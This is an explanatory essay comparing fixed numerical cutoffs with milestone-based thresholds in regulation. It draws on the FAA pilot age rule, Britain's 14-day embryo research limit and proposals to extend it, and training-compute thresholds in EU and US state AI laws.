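# Fixed Numerical Cutoffs and Milestone-Based Thresholds in the Regulation of Fast-Moving Technologies

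## What a regulatory threshold does and two ways to set one

A regulatory threshold is the point at which a legal duty, review or ban begins to apply, so that a company or laboratory may have to file a report, admit an inspector or stop work. Regulators of fast-moving technologies set thresholds in two main ways. One is to state a fixed number. Several countries, for example, forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The other is to name a milestone, such as the first trace of a body axis in an embryo, or an AI model's ability to help a novice build a weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading AI developers, have written safety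 frameworks around milestones. Under these frameworks, when a model reaches a listed capability, the company is expected to strengthen security and tighten controls on the model's release.

### Sharp lines through gradual risks

Most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that the state's governor requested. But most legal duties either apply in full or not at all. A firm needs to know whether it must keep a record, for example, before an inspector arrives. A threshold also lets a small agency concentrate on a few cases and leave the rest alone.

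The target of a rule is what the regulator ultimately cares about, such as the moral status of an embryo or the risk that an AI system causes a catastrophe. Sometimes a regulator can attach a number to the target. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a number is only as reliable as the risk estimates behind it, and they judged those estimates still highly unreliable for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major AI framework had yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. Regulators who cannot reliably measure the target use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for it.

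A proxy never fits its target exactly. A rule that relies on one is over-inclusive when it catches cases it was not meant for, and under-inclusive when it misses cases it was meant for. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen, which is both because it keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive.

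### Ten pilots

An old American rule about airline pilots is a useful example for comparing the two kinds of threshold because it needs no technical explanation. From 1959, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred anyone who had reached the age of 60 from piloting a commercial flight, using age as a proxy for the risk of an accident. A milestone-based rule might instead have grounded pilots when they first failed a simulator test. The table sorts ten invented pilots under both rules. Its third column shows which of them are in fact unsafe, information no real regulator has.

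| Pilot | Age | Unsafe in fact? | Fails the test? | Result of the age-60 rule | Result of the test rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | No | No | Flies | Flies |
| B | 49 | Yes | No | Flies (error) | Flies (error) |
| C | 53 | No | No | Flies | Flies |
| D | 57 | Yes | Yes | Flies (error) | Grounded |
| E | 59 | No | Yes | Flies | Grounded (error) |
| F | 61 | No | No | Grounded (error) | Flies |
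| G | 62 | No | No | Grounded (error) | Flies |
| H | 64 | Yes | Yes | Grounded | Grounded |
| I | 66 | No | No | Grounded (error) | Flies |
| J | 69 | Yes | Yes | Grounded | Grounded |

The age rule makes five errors. It grounds three safe pilots (F, G and I), which is over-inclusion, and misses two unsafe ones (B and D), which is under-inclusion. The test rule makes two errors, one of each type. It grounds E, a safe pilot who had a bad day, and misses B, whose heart condition the simulator cannot detect.

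Moving the cutoff mostly trades one kind of error for the other. At 65 the age rule would wrongly ground only one pilot but miss three unsafe ones; at 55 it would wrongly ground four and miss one. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes the same trade-off for AI, where a low cutoff may be over-inclusive and a high one under-inclusive. The choice also depends on how much harm each error does. If missing an unsafe pilot does ten times the harm of grounding a safe one, the total harm is 31 units at 65, 23 at 60 and 14 at 55, compared with 11 under the test rule.

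The test rule's advantage over the age rule depends entirely on the quality of the test. If a noisier simulator passed D and failed F and G, the test rule would ground three safe pilots and miss two unsafe ones, the same as the age rule. Every test result would also be open to dispute, unlike a date of birth.

The real FAA faced this problem. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, the FAA admitted that its rule would ground fit pilots, but argued that the ability to fly generally declines with age and that no test could yet reliably measure the decline in an individual. The FAA repeatedly promoted research into a more individual standard, without success, and refused every request for an exemption.

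Schauer's account of rules explains this apparently stubborn refusal. On his view, a rule exists only to the extent that officials follow it even when it gives the wrong answer in a particular case. An official who reopens the question for each healthy 61-year-old is using 60 as a rule of thumb, and must do all the work that the number was supposed to save. Having a threshold therefore means accepting some errors. ACUS adds that the FAA's clear rule had a hidden drawback, because it drew frequent attacks and requests for waivers.

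### Fixed numbers, milestones, rules and standards

A fixed number, often called a bright line, sets the threshold at a quantity that people can count or measure, such as days, tons, dollars, or operations. A milestone sets the threshold at an event or ability in the thing being regulated, such as a stage of development or a dangerous capability. The duty begins whenever the event happens or the ability appears.

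Lawyers have long argued over a related distinction between rules and standards. Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) illustrates it with three versions of the pilot regulation: a ban after the sixtieth birthday, a ban on anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident", and a long set of tables combining age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other signs. The birthday ban and the tables are rules because the regulator decides in advance what they cover. The "unreasonable risk" ban is a standard because nobody knows exactly what it covers until an official or a court judges a case.

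In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that rules typically cost more to create, since somebody has to do the research and drafting beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because each person deciding how to act, and each judge afterwards, has to work out what they require. Rules are therefore more likely to be cheaper overall when the same question comes up often. If a rule costs $1 million more than a standard to write and saves $2,000 each time somebody applies it, it makes up the difference after 500 cases. Kaplow also argued that people who can cheaply find out what the law requires before they act are more likely to comply, which also favours rules.

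Two American programmes fit this pattern. About 1.2 million people applied for Social Security disability benefits in 1980, and by then the agency had replaced a short, vague definition of disability with a detailed grid. ACUS thought the extra precision was sound. It doubted that precise criteria for bank charters would justify the effort of writing them and the errors they would cause, because applications were few and the danger that a new bank would do harm depended on shifting market conditions.

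A milestone can be a rule rather than a standard, just as a fixed number can. Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards concerns when somebody supplies the content of the law, and *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates that from how finely the law distinguishes between cases. A legislator can name a visible structure in an embryo in advance, and a biologist can look for it under a microscope. Numbers can be very hard to establish. Treaties have capped underground nuclear tests by explosive yield, for example, which a rival government has to estimate from a distance.

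Vague wording can also make a milestone close to a standard. If a safety framework requires action once a model gives a novice "meaningful" help with a weapon, evaluators determine much of the rule's content only when they review the test results and decide what counts as meaningful.

### The measures used for AI

The AI cases often refer to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single calculation on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is measured in total FLOP, not FLOP per second, which is a measure of chip speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), liken the total to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip,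 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take more than 50,000 of these chips.

A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Companies or regulators use it to judge whether the model has reached a milestone. The test might consist of a series of hacking tasks, or measure how much the model's advice helps people without training in biology.

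Koessler and colleagues describe training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Capability is the more direct measure of risk, but it leaves out how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Compute is less direct but much easier to measure. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that regulators in the jurisdictions it examined relied on figures that developers reported themselves, and had no independent technical means of checking them.

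### What happens at the line

How much a misplaced threshold matters depends on what it triggers. Bommasani and colleagues collect examples from American law that run from light to heavy:

- **A record.** Businesses with annual revenue under $500,000 fall below one of the thresholds for record-keeping duties in federal labour law.
- **A closer review.** Banks with at least $250 billion in assets come under heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.
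- **A licence.** A chemical plant that could emit 100 tons a year of a regulated air pollutant needs a permit.
- **A ban.** Manufacturers may not sell children's products in which any accessible part contains more than 100 parts per million of lead.

A badly placed threshold does more harm if it wrongly bars a manufacturer from selling a product than if it makes a business spend time on unnecessary records. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a misplaced compute threshold for AI has little downside if it only requires developers to register, but that a threshold that blocks a model's release needs careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to adapt it later.

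For example, if crossing the threshold had meant an extra medical examination instead of retirement for the ten pilots, the FAA could have set it at 45. It would then have examined all four unsafe pilots, but five of the appointments would have been unnecessary.

A regulation can also set two thresholds on the same measure, with different duties at each. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, would monitor training runs from 10^22 FLOP and prohibit them above 10^24. A run at the lower threshold takes 16 advanced chips about a week, and models of that size have so far appeared harmless, so the treaty would very often cover runs that pose no danger. This is tolerable because runs between the two thresholds would only be monitored, although giving inspectors access to a company's training data is not a trivial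 burden.

Timing also limits the choice of trigger. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts but can evaluate the model only afterwards. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a duty about how to handle training data makes little sense if the developer learns only after release that it applies. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as an early filter to pick out models for scrutiny, and capability to decide whether a company must add safeguards or pause.

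### Three tests for a threshold

The choice between a number and a milestone depends on more than how many errors each produces. Diver judged regulations by whether their words had a settled meaning, whether people could apply them without great effort, and whether they produced the results the regulator wanted. Three related tests are more useful for technologies that change quickly and attract heavy lobbying.

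Legibility is how easily people can see where a threshold is, why it is there and whether someone has crossed it. The reason matters because a rule can be easy to apply correctly and still be impossible to defend. Diver imagined, for example, a rule barring anyone whose surname ends in a vowel from being a pilot.

A threshold resists disputes over evidence if it keeps working when people with a stake in the outcome contest the facts. A company close to the threshold has an incentive to question the test, and a government may have an incentive to question a rival's figures. It helps if outsiders can repeat the measurement. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, widespread non-compliance can leave the rule with little effect.

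A threshold is durable if it keeps separating the cases it was meant to separate as the science changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the metrics that define frontier AI today, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, may not work as well a year from now. Numbers and milestones can both fail to last, in different ways. If medicine keeps people healthy for longer, an unchanged age limit of 60 grounds more fit pilots every decade. If engineers build a better simulator, a pilot who passed the simulator test last year may fail it this year even though their reflexes are no slower.

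## The fourteen-day limit on embryo research

British law on embryo research combines a milestone with a fixed number. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, nobody may keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory after a structure called the primitive streak has appeared, and the law treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days. For about 25 years no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach either threshold. In 2016 two teams came within a day or two of the limit. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an influential British advisory body, proposed a new limit of 30 days in *Policy options for the future of the 14-day rule*.

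### The primitive streak

In the first week after fertilisation, a human embryo divides into a cluster of cells, which then forms a hollow ball. The outer layer will form much of the placenta, and some of the cells inside will form the body. Around day six or seven, the ball begins to burrow into the lining of the womb, a process called implantation. About a week later, a groove called the primitive streak forms in the layer of cells that will become the body. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) explains that the streak establishes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, in which a single layer of cells turns into three. Each layer later forms different organs.

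The streak acquired moral importance because, until about the time it appears, one embryo can still split into twins and two embryos can merge into one. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, credits the developmental biologist Anne McLaren with proposing the streak as a stopping point. McLaren said that if she had to name the stage at which she "began being me", it would be this one.

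The argument proves less than it seems to, because an embryo that might still divide is alive and human even if it is hard to regard as one particular person. Matthews, Iltis and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* that some people reject the argument because they object to destroying human life at any stage. Jonathan Montgomery, a law professor and former chair of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, went further in his introduction to the Council's *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), writing that there had never been a consensus on why the streak matters morally.

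### Why the Warnock committee counted days

After the birth in 1978 of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), British public opinion grew more critical of the technique. The government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on IVF and embryo research. A US government report had suggested a 14-day limit in 1979, according to the Baker Institute's *The Warnock Report and International Human Embryo Research Policies*, but it never became American law. The British version, set out in the Warnock Report (Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology, 1984), had much more influence.

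The committee declined to say when a person begins to exist. It called such questions "complex amalgams of factual and moral judgements" and asked instead how people ought to treat an embryo. Nor did biology offer it an obvious place to stop. Development is continuous, the committee reasoned, and each stage has to happen at the right time for the next to follow, so no stage matters more than any other. It still thought that a precise limit was necessary to calm public anxiety. Several were on offer:

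| Proposed limit | Days after fertilisation | Who favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Implantation begins | About 5 to 7 | Some groups that gave evidence |
| Implantation ends | About 11 | Medical Research Council, Royal College of Physicians |
| A count of days | 14 | British Medical Association |
| Early neural development begins | 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists |
| The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, begins to close | 22 to 23 | Some of those who thought that only pain mattered |
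| The nervous system begins to work | Unknown in 1984 | Others who thought that only pain mattered |

The committee took the primitive streak as its reference point because it marked the start of the embryo's development as an individual. Most authorities dated the streak to about day 15, and the committee wanted research to end before then, so it recommended a limit of 14 days, which left a small safety margin. Under its proposal, time spent frozen would not count toward the limit, and growing an embryo past it would be a crime. Three members who opposed all embryo research dissented.

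The committee could have recommended a ban from the appearance of the streak. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, Warnock preferred a number because a successful law relies on certainty, and people can apply and monitor a count of days more consistently than a point in development. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". She added that everyone can keep and examine records. An inspector can compare two dates in a laboratory's files a month later, but only someone who looked at the embryo at the time can say whether it had a streak.

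Critics among both supporters and opponents of embryo research called the fourteen-day limit arbitrary. As Cavaliere recounts, they agreed that nobody could find a moral difference between embryos 13, 14 and 15 days old. Supporters concluded that research should continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive, and opponents concluded that it should stop altogether. The complaint is fair, and the committee had said much the same about the biology, but it applies equally to any day after fertilisation and is therefore an objection to compromise in general. Warnock answered that there were reasons for the number.

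The number also had a political use. In the Progress Educational Trust's *Baroness Mary Warnock interview on the 14 day rule*, Warnock called the cutoff "the only reason it managed to get through Parliament".

### How the 1990 Act combines the two thresholds

Parliament combined the committee's number with a developmental milestone. Under section 3 of the Act, no licence can permit a researcher to keep or use an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". A further clause provides that the streak "is to be taken to have appeared" by the end of 14 days. Lawyers call this a deeming clause, because it treats an event as having happened whether or not it has. The count starts on the day the process of creating the embryo began and excludes any time in storage.

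Suppose a laboratory fertilises an egg on 1 March. That counts as the first day, so the period ends at the end of 14 March. If the primitive streak appears early, on 13 March, the researchers have to stop that day. If no streak has appeared by the end of 14 March, they still have to stop. If they freeze the embryo on 5 March and thaw it three months later, the deadline also moves three months later.

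The number is thus a backstop that applies only if the primitive streak has not already appeared. Montgomery pointed out that the law should properly be called the "primitive streak rule", but almost everybody calls it the 14-day rule, with good reason. If the streak usually appears on day 14 or 15, the time limit will usually apply first, and the streak will matter only for embryos that develop unusually fast.

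The deeming clause also prevents disputes over whether a particular embryo has reached the milestone. A researcher found with a 16-day-old embryo cannot argue in defence that it developed late, which matters because the penalty is up to ten years in prison. The clause is deliberately over-inclusive, since it stops research on some embryos that have not reached the milestone.

An embryo younger than 14 days has some legal protection. Researchers need a licence from the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), for one or more of eight purposes listed in law, such as learning about the causes of miscarriage. Montgomery described the threshold as a boundary between questions that the law leaves open and one that it has closed. The regulator weighs each project on its merits up to 14 days, but after that no result could be important enough to justify the work, and only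 Parliament can change this.

He also noticed that the members of Parliament who voted for the limit did not have to agree on the reason for it. One might have cared about twinning, another about pain, and a third might have wanted the strictest limit that could pass. The number also kept the debate narrow, because when members raised the prospect of experiments on embryos that could feel, ministers could reply that nobody proposed allowing them.

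Matthews and colleagues found that some other countries' laws defined the limit by the number of days, some by the appearance of the primitive streak, and others by both. Canada, South Korea and Sweden wrote 14 days into law. Germany and Italy were among the countries that banned all research on human embryos. The United States withheld federal money, but research past day 14 remained legal if privately funded.

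### The limit comes within reach

When the Warnock committee met, embryos survived in the laboratory for less than a week. In 2016 two teams, one at the Rockefeller University in New York and the other in Britain, reported keeping embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. Both ended their experiments by day 14 or when the primitive streak formed. The law required the British team to stop, but the American team was following a norm that had no legal force in New York.

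That norm seems to have held since then. In 2025 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reported that its reviews had found no study in which researchers had grown a human embryo past day 14, even in places where the law might allow it. This is strong evidence of restraint, but technical difficulty may be part of the reason. The 2016 embryos grew without any maternal tissue and did not develop entirely normally. Scientists have kept monkey embryos alive for about 27 days, though not yet reliably, and the same methods may not work for human embryos.

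The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) was the first major body to loosen the limit. Many scientists follow its guidelines even where no law requires it. BioEdge's *Another team of researchers calls for the 14-day limit on embryo experimentation* reports that the bioethicist Insoo Hyun and colleagues had urged the society to consider a cautious, stepwise approach. In 2021 the ISSCR removed research past 14 days from its list of prohibited activities without setting a new numerical limit. It called for public discussion in each country and left room for specialist committees to review individual projects where the public and the law supported them.

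A long-standing member of the society wrote in *Weekly reads* (2025) that leaving the matter open-ended was "unnecessarily risky". The change had no immediate effect in Britain, where the limit is set by law, but scientists in countries with no such law could no longer look up a limit in the society's guidelines.

In legal terms, the society had replaced a rule with a standard. Case-by-case review has its own drawbacks. Matthews and colleagues point out that it needs explicit criteria and committees with enough expertise and authority to apply them, and that different committees may decide similar cases differently.

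### From 14 days to 28, and then to 30

Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, asked whether to double the limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended 28 days in 2023. The HFEA told the British government in 2024 that there were good arguments for a 28-day limit. In July 2025, *Nature* published *Human embryo research*, a road map towards that limit by De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues.

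The choice of 28 days is based largely on when other tissue becomes available for research. From about four weeks, researchers can study tissue from miscarriages and terminated pregnancies. Such tissue is very scarce before then, so the period between days 14 and 28 is often called a "black box". Greely (2022), in *The 14-Day Embryo Rule*, proposed basing the limit mainly on this gap, and put the end of the gap at four or five weeks after fertilisation.

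This reason differs in kind from Warnock's. The 14-day limit was a proxy for the point at which an embryo becomes an individual, while a limit based on the supply of tissue is a proxy for whether scientists need laboratory embryos at all. An embryo does not change in any morally important way on the day other sources become available. A limit based on need could also move down, because Greely's reason for allowing work on embryos in the third week of development would weaken if researchers found another good way to study that week.

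The road map adds a biological marker, the closure of the neural tube. According to Briefly's *Human embryo research*, which quotes the road map, this closure is a "visible indicator" that gives researchers a clear cutoff. Matthews and colleagues had specified that researchers must be able to see such a marker easily and without disturbing the experiment, or they may pass the limit by accident. The primitive streak meets this condition in a normal embryo.

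Neural tube closure works less well as a threshold than the primitive streak, because closing takes days. Matthews and colleagues date its beginning to about day 17, while the Warnock committee dated it to day 22 or 23. The final stage comes around the end of the fourth week. A law would have to specify completion, but in spina bifida, one of the conditions that researchers most want to understand, part of the tube fails to close. A law based on closure alone would therefore never require anyone to stop research on an embryo with this defect. For this reason, neural tube closure needs a numerical time limit alongside it even more than the streak did.

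The HFEA wanted to set a maximum and also restrict individual projects within it. In *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson explained that each project going past 14 days should have to justify the number of days it needed. The general principle would be to grow embryos for the shortest time that could answer the scientific question.

The HFEA's recommendation prompted the Nuffield Council's review (Marsden, 2026, *The ethics of extending limit on embryo research*). Devaney, who chaired the working group, had expected to finish in mid-2026 (Devaney, 2025, *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research*), but the final report came out on 8 December. The report keeps the HFEA's design and raises the maximum to 30 days. Under this proposal, the regulator would write each project's own limit into its licence and enforce it (Nuffield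 Council on Bioethics, 2026). For example, a team studying gastrulation might receive permission up to day 21 and would breach its licence on day 22, even though the legal maximum would be 30 days.

The two extra days are meant to improve the chance of observing the last stage of neural tube closure, according to *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*. The working group also considered 56 days, the usual boundary between an embryo and a fetus. By then most of the main organs have formed and scientists could study how they interact, but the 110 members of the public whom the group consulted were less supportive of this limit.

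The legal limit in Britain is still 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The HFEA can only advise, and changing the limit would require an Act of Parliament. PoliticsHome reports that the government has promised in general terms to modernise regulation to keep pace with new technologies. But when the Nuffield Council published its findings, it was unclear whether legislators would accept them.

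### A limit that cost nothing

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret the years when nobody could grow embryos long enough to reach the limit. Matthews and colleagues observe that scientists gave up very little in 1990, because the law forbade something they could not do. Opponents of embryo research gave up the complete ban they preferred. The limit has required both sides to give something up only since 2016.

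People who want to move the limit can argue that it deserves no special respect, because Parliament never had to weigh the knowledge that would be lost. There was no prospect of obtaining that knowledge at the time. But the same history supports the opposite conclusion. Under the bargain, researchers immediately received legal permission to work on embryos, while opponents received a promise that would matter only later. If the limit moves as soon as it begins to restrict research, that promise was worth very little, and people may doubt that scientists will respect the next one.

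In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, suggested that the limit may always have been a symbol of what the public would accept rather than a moral constraint.

The argument from the bargain is strong against scientists who would move the limit by themselves, but weaker against Parliament, which made the bargain and can reopen it in public. Cavaliere values the limit because it is a compromise, but she does not rule out changing it. She argues that any decision has to respect the range of moral views that produced the compromise.

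Warnock wanted to keep the fourteen-day limit. In her later interview she credited it with getting the law passed and said that she "wouldn't want it to change". Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who led the British team in 2016, was also cautious at first. Matthews and colleagues list her with Warnock among those who thought the limit should not move without more rigorous debate. By 2025 she had co-written the road map to 28 days.

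Supporters of an extension expect it to improve IVF and help explain miscarriages and congenital conditions. Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, said in response to the Nuffield report that scientists have to study the stages at which these conditions arise. The HFEA, the British regulator, also argued that it was ethical to learn as much as possible from each donated embryo. Patients donated around 17,000 embryos to British research in 2004 and only 675 in 2019.

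Smajdor replied that the benefits are speculative and that the scientists who promise them stand to gain most directly. She thinks scientists' earlier large promises about cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Ben Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Arizona State University, accepts that experiments past day 14 would probably produce discoveries, but does not think the discoveries would justify the experiments. He points out that destroying groups of neurons in a living volunteer's brain would also produce medical knowledge, yet nobody may do it even with the volunteer's consent.

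Another objection to extending the limit is that scientists have not yet made full use of the fourteen days. Before 2016 they could study only about the first seven, so they still have the second week to explore. The HFEA agreed that much remained to be learned about that week but thought that later stages would provide different insights. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust, a charity concerned with fertility and genetics, added that the current limit discourages even projects that only come close to day 14. If so, the threat of prison for exceeding the limit also deters scientists from research that the law allows.

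Feasibility is a poor argument for any particular number. According to Cavaliere, a common argument for extending the limit is that the research is useful and now possible, so the law should allow it. The same argument would apply again as soon as somebody could grow an embryo to day 31, which is why opponents speak of a slippery slope. Anyone defending a limit of 28 or 30 days therefore has to justify stopping there as well as going past 14.

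The development of the nervous system could supply one. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London and another author of the road map, says that an embryo at 30 days is still a long way from feeling pain. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* describes British work from 2021 on rare embryos aged 16 to 19 days, in which neural differentiation had not yet begun. This is good evidence for people who think that an embryo's moral status depends on its capacity to feel. It doesn't affect the argument about individuality, which holds that the important change has already happened by the third week, or the view that an embryo deserves full protection from fertilisation.

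### Embryo models without a first day

Researchers can now avoid some of these questions by using stem cells to grow structures that resemble parts of an embryo, called stem cell-based embryo models. Some reproduce a single process, while others contain many of an embryo's tissues and some of the tissues that support it in the womb. These models are made without fertilising an egg, so there is no day of fertilisation from which to count fourteen days.

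A laboratory could count days from when it put the stem cells in a dish, but the count would mean little because models do not pass through the stages of development in order and at the usual speed. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a model that imitates gastrulation after fewer than 14 days in the laboratory, without ever forming a primitive streak. They date gastrulation to around day 17 in a human embryo. Neither threshold in the 1990 Act would stop the experiment, even though the model had passed the stage at which work on an embryo must end.

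Some existing embryo models closely resemble parts of an embryo at 18 to 21 days but generally lack the region where the brain develops and the tissues needed for implantation. Matthews and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such models could not become fully functional embryos, and many scientists therefore think the 14-day limit should not apply to them. But neither a count of days nor the absence of a primitive streak would distinguish a harmless fragment from a nearly complete model. Both thresholds worked as proxies for an embryo's stage of development because ordinary embryos, unlike models, develop in a predictable order.

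British law does not explicitly cover embryo models. Thompson called the Act's definition of an embryo vague and "now arguably inadequate", and asked how closely a model would have to resemble an embryo before it needed oversight. Ministers can propose regulations that extend the definition to other entities containing human DNA. For now, British researchers have a voluntary code of practice from 2024. It sets no general limit on how many days a model can be grown, and a committee considers how long each project needs.

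The ISSCR takes a similar approach. Its 2021 guidelines required closer review for models of a whole embryo than for models of only a part. As models improved, that distinction became hard to maintain, and the society dropped it in 2025. Every three-dimensional human model now needs a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. The society also bans transferring a model into the womb of a person or an animal, and growing one to the point where it might be able to survive. The guidelines set no other stopping point, so researchers propose one for each experiment and their reviewers decide whether to accept it.

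The Dutch Health Council preferred to bring the most complete embryo models under the same limit as embryos. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *28 day rule for embryo research in the Netherlands*, the council would treat a model as a "non-conventional embryo" if it contains the structures needed to represent the development of an entire embryo. It would then apply the 28-day limit, because nobody can yet rule out that such a model could grow into a human being. This covers the models that cause most concern, but somebody still has to decide whether a model is complete enough and which day counts as its first.

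*A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (*Cell*, 2026) proposes limits based on anatomy instead. Ordinary oversight would end when the neural tube closes, or when the model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that later form vertebrae and muscles. An embryo reaches this stage at about day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56. Having two markers makes it harder for a model to pass the limit just because it lacks one structure, as a model without a primitive streak does today. A model with neither a neural tube nor limb buds could still grow indefinitely, and reviewers would have to decide whether it resembled an embryo closely enough for that to matter.

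## Compute cutoffs in AI law

AI laws in the European Union and three American states use training compute as a proxy, much as British embryo law uses days. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois chose 10^26, following an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The case for compute

A legislature that wants to regulate the most dangerous AI models has to describe them before anyone knows which ones they are. Heim and Koessler argue that compute is currently the best way to do this. Their argument starts with training, in which computers repeatedly adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that turn its input into output, to make its predictions more accurate. Researchers call the remaining error the loss, and have found that it falls fairly regularly as developers use more compute, a pattern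 known as a scaling law. Models with a lower loss usually do better at practical tasks. More capable models can also do more damage, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and because more people come to rely on them.

Compute is therefore linked to risk through three inexact steps, from compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to risk. On some tasks, for example, performance fell as models grew and then rose again at larger sizes, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The errors compound across the steps. If the correlation at each step were 0.8, and nothing else connected compute with risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy".

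They still prefer compute for practical reasons. It is a single number that a developer can calculate easily. It is also hard to manipulate. A company could make a model do badly on one test without weakening it much, but with a given training method, cutting the compute makes the model worse. Because a company can estimate the total before training starts, a regulator can require it to protect the model from theft during training.

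Outsiders can in principle check how much compute went into training a model. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares most universities and small firms.

### Estimating a model's total

The standard estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

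A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

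This is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one. To reach 10^26 with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those parameters count in the formula. For a model that has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, the number to enter is 40 billion.

The total can also be calculated from hardware records by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and actual speed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used this method in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* in March 2024 to estimate the cost of reaching each threshold. He assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip would run at 40% of its rated speed and rent for $2 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 35 million chip-hours, or ten weeks on 20,000 chips. He added 50% for bugs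 and other mishaps, which brought the cost to about $104 million, compared with about $10 million for 10^25.

There was no standard method for measuring training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024. They did not think the details mattered much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold every year. At that rate, an error of 20% equals less than two months of growth. An error of that size matters little to a regulator looking at the whole industry, but it could determine whether a company whose estimate comes to 95% of the threshold is actually above it.

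### What each law requires

The laws attach different duties to their numbers. The American state laws also have a second test, based on revenue, for the heavier duties.

| Law | Training compute above | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training plans, security and safety test results |
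| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | None | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue for heavier duties | All: publish a transparency report; report safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework |
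| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10^26 | Same as California | Similar to New York; large developers also need a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill, July 2026) | 10^26 | Two tiers, based on revenue and AI spending | Large developers: safety framework, yearly audit and registration. Very large developers: continuing assessment by a licensed outside body |

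The executive order mainly gave the government information. Companies had to report training that was planned or under way, how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler thought a company with no results to report would look irresponsible.

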